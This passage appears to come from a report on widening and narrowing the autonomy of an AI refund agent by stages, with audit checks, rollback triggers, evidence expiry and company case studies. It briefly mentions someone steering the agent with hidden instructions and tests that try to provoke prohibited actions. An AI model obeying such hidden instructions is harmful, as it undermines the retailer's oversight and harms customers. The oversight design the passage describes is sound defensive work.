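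The evidence must also match what the agent will be allowed to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) judges past evidence against the authority the agent would have after the change, and doesn't accept skill at analysis as evidence of skill at acting alone. Under that rule, 400 audited refunds of about $35 are weak evidence of how the agent will handle refunds of $150, and a good score with simulated customers is weak evidence of how it will do with real ones. Even the approved refunds are incomplete evidence, because dishonest customers may behave differently once they learn that nobody looks at a $190 claim.

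### Widening by stages

A passed test therefore justifies only a first step. The supervisors could raise the limit to $100, then $150, then $200, which keeps the largest possible error small at first. But they couldn't infer much about $190 refunds from a good record on $90 ones. They could instead let the agent pay a random share of all 250 refunds, which keeps the mix of cases the same and leaves the rest as a comparison group. A fraudster also couldn't predict whether a person would see a claim.

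| Stage | Refunds the agent pays alone | What supervisors check afterwards | When the stage can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A random quarter, about 62 a month | All of them | After 100 checks, about seven weeks |
| 2 | A random half, 125 a month | Half of them | After another 100 checks, about seven weeks |
| 3 | All 250 | One in five, 50 a month | No end date |

If the test was wrong and the true error rate is 3%, the first stage costs the retailer about $205 a month. The one-in-five checking rate in the last stage is *HAIF*'s starting point for teams with no history of their own. These checks take just over 3 of the 17 hours saved.

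The supervisors need a rule for errors in these stages too. An agent that meets the 1% standard still has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 refunds, so a single ordinary mistake shouldn't stop the rollout. The chance of three or more errors is only 8% for that agent, but 58% for one with a 3% error rate, so the retailer stops the rollout at three.

### Moving down at once

The agent loses autonomy on weaker evidence than it needed to gain it, because restricting it unnecessarily costs less than missing a fault. Returning these refunds to T2 for a month when nothing is wrong costs $500 in unneeded approvals, while leaving the agent alone after a faulty update that makes it approve one bad refund in five costs $5,500. Moving down is therefore cheaper whenever the chance of such a fault is above about 9%, so supervisors don't have to be 95% sure of the fault before they do it.

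Several proposals make it easier to lower an agent's autonomy than to raise it. In Weber and Taneja's framework, the system automatically lowers the agent's tier when quality falls, and raising it again requires new evidence and a new authorization. *HAIF* lets any team member lower a tier without formal approval after one critical error or two review cycles above the threshold. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, lowers the level automatically when, for example, a model upgrade worsens a measured result. None of these works tested its rules for raising and lowering autonomy with live customers. Weber and Taneja's trial used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and measured only answer quality, as judged by an AI model.

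| What happens | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| The agent pays a refund to the wrong card | Returns the whole group of refunds to T2 |
| Supervisors find three errors in the last 100 checks | Returns the group to T2 |
| Supervisors fall behind on the checks that the tier depends on | Cuts the share the agent pays alone |
| Automatic refunds reach the daily cap | Pauses them until someone finds the cause |
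| The action log and the payment system disagree about what the agent paid | Pauses them |
| Someone seems to be steering the agent with hidden instructions | Pauses them |

Lowering the agent's autonomy sends the action to a person. Pausing stops the action altogether, which makes sense when nobody knows what the agent is doing or how many customers it affects. Customers then get a message that a decision will come the next working day.

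Lowering the agent's autonomy also creates problems that the retailer has to plan for. Returning the 1,600 small refunds to T2 would take supervisors 107 hours a month that they don't have, and they would soon approve refunds without looking at them. For those refunds, a better fallback is the previous version of the agent's software, whose record still applies if nothing else has changed. Frequent moves up and down would also confuse everyone, so *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a cool-down period after each change. The retailer also requires someone to find the cause and the agent to pass the test again.

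### When evidence expires

The test result applies to one version of the agent, serving certain customers under certain rules. Hsu and colleagues therefore give each Profile a validity window and a list of changes that end it early. In both of their worked examples, the Profile is valid for one month or until a material change to the model, the tools or the controls, whichever comes first. Changes that normally void a Profile include a new setting, a more consequential kind of action, the removal of a critical control and a model update that could alter the tested behavior. Smaller changes may need only a partial retest. In their example of a bank's payments agent, the bank responds to a new model version from the supplier by suspending the Profile until it has retested the agent.

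For the retailer's refunds, the list might look like this.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every judgement the agent makes | Replays the 500 past refunds before switching, then returns the group to T2 and repeats the test |
| New tool or wider login | What the agent can do by combining tools | Tests the prohibited actions again |
| Changed returns policy | Refunds that the new policy affects | Retests those and keeps the rest |
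| New country or language | Nothing about existing customers | Starts the new customers at T2 |
| New season | The mix of requests | Recalculates the average from the error share of each kind |

An agent's average error rate can change with the season even when the agent doesn't. Suppose it gets 5% of gift returns wrong and 0.5% of other returns. In October, when gifts are 5% of returns, its average error rate is 0.7% and it passes the test. In January, when gifts are 30% of returns, the average is 1.9%. Supervisors can foresee this if they record errors separately for each kind of return, and they can send gift returns to a person until February.

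A one-month window is hard to combine with a strict test at this volume. Once the agent pays all 250 refunds alone, the supervisors check 50 a month, and 50 checks without an error show only that the error rate is below about 6%. Reaching 300 checks takes six months. The retailer can split the renewal in two. Every month, someone confirms that nothing on the list has changed and that the controls still work, for example by trying a $300 refund and checking that the software blocks it. Every six months, the supervisors judge the error rate on the latest 300 checks. Hsu and colleagues also mention a stricter option, in which the Profile lapses after a set number of days unless someone renews it with fresh information, so it won't stay in force just because the company forgot to review it.

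### Companies that widened and drew back

The best-known reversal is at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, reported that Klarna's AI assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month in 2024, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Few companies publish a figure for repeat inquiries, but Klarna's figures are averages from a single month.

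In May 2025, Klarna's head, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in the decision and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Klarna started recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. Ivanova gives no figure for the fall in quality, so it is unclear which requests went badly. One outside engineer who tried the assistant found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to human support. This is at least as consistent with a shortage of good support staff as with a fault in the assistant.

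The retreat was also small. Klarna had two new freelance representatives at that point, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees, up from 700 in 2024, and had saved $60 million, according to Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union wrote in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that staff saw calls rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. The bank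 told the news site Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologized to the staff. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

The bank had counted the calls that the bot saved but overlooked the total that still reached people. Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls saved a week was weak support for cutting 45 jobs, because it comes to only about nine calls per person per working day. If the bank's contact center takes 50,000 phone calls a day, as Microsoft says in a 2026 account of its work there, the bot saved under 1% of all calls, a change small enough that an ordinary busy month could hide it.

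Both companies reversed a staffing decision and kept expanding their AI systems. Microsoft reports that about 84.6% of the Commonwealth Bank's self-service messaging conversations in May 2026 were resolved without leaving that channel. This is close to a containment rate, and Microsoft gives no repeat-contact rate. The bank now sends regulated matters such as fraud disputes down a fixed path and expects a person to help customers who seem vulnerable. It has also widened access in stages. Murdoch and Thomas reported for Reuters in *CBA chief Matt Comyn says Australia must retain economic value of AI* (October 2026) that the bank's newest AI chat can see customers' banking details and is open only to selected customers.

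The retailer should be careful about cutting representatives as soon as its agent passes a test. T3 relies on a person who can take over. Cutting those people would remove a control that the test depended on, which would void the result under the rules of Hsu and colleagues.

Rehiring seems fairly common, though the evidence is limited. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* describes a 2026 survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, in which 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers said their organization had cut a role mainly because of AI and then rehired for the same role. Among those who rehired, 40% cited knowledge of the organization that AI couldn't replace, 38% an unexpected need for human oversight and 35% disappointing productivity. The survey covers all kinds of work, not just customer service, and relies on managers' memories. Robert Half also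 has a commercial interest in the results.

### Where wide autonomy held

Commerzbank, a German bank, lets its agent Ava handle credit card requests, balance questions and account adjustments. According to Microsoft's *Commerzbank AG fuels 30,000 monthly conversations with Foundry Agent Service*, Ava handles more than 30,000 conversations a month and resolves about 75% of them alone. The bank plans to extend Ava to lending.

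Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, has a chatbot that can answer about 47% of customer inquiries. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports that the company kept about 8,500 jobs and retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers. Bank of America's assistant Erica handles a narrow range of simple tasks and is backed by people. *How CX Leaders Can Build Customer Trust With AI Agents* (Wilson, 2026) presents it as a model.

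Here "held" means that the company has kept the system and says it is pleased. The Commerzbank and Ingka reports give the share of requests the AI can handle, but none of the three reports includes an error rate or the number of customers who came back. The 75% figure comes from a supplier that wants to sell the same product to others. Still, all three companies kept people available, and Ava's account adjustments show that a bank will let an agent change records on its own.

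### Failing on rare cases

An agent can earn autonomy by handling common cases and then fail on a rare one that the test never included. Suppose one refund in 500 involves an order that two people paid for, and the agent always gets these wrong. A test of 300 cases has a 55% chance of including none of them. Even if one turned up, the agent could still pass the 474-case test. The cases an agent can't resolve can also be very different from those it can. IBM's internal assistant resolves 94% of routine staff questions, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*, but the remaining 6%, some of which call for ethical judgement, still need a person.

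A cap on losses limits the damage even from cases nobody foresaw. The agent would get an order with two payers about once every two months, so with a $200 limit its mistakes would cost at most about $100 a month, against $500 saved. But rare cases can suddenly become common, as the double charges did when the checkout failed. The same can happen when a fraudster finds a gap and shares it. The retailer therefore sets a separate cap of $2,000 a day on the new group of refunds, about twice a normal day's total.

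The supervisors can also look for rare cases. A random check of 50 refunds a month would turn up an order with two payers once in ten months. The software can instead send a supervisor every refund with an unusual feature, such as a split payment, a second refund on the same order or an order more than a year old. Hsu and colleagues want tests to cover routine work as well as problems such as conflicting instructions, outdated data, failing tools, delayed handovers and attempts to provoke a prohibited action. The supervisors can write these test cases themselves instead of waiting for customers to bring them.

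When each kind of request has its own tier, the kinds that are too rare to test can stay under human approval. If orders with split payments produce five refunds a month, collecting 300 takes five years, so these refunds stay at T2. A supervisor who has never seen such an order may get it wrong too, but she can ask a colleague or call the customer.

These replies work only when the retailer can estimate and cap the cost of the worst outcome, which it can't do for a lamp that gives someone an electric shock. If the retailer will accept at most one mishandled danger report in 10,000, it would need 30,000 checked reports without an error before letting the agent handle them alone. At 50 reports a month, that would take 50 years, so immediate transfer to a trained representative remains a fixed rule.
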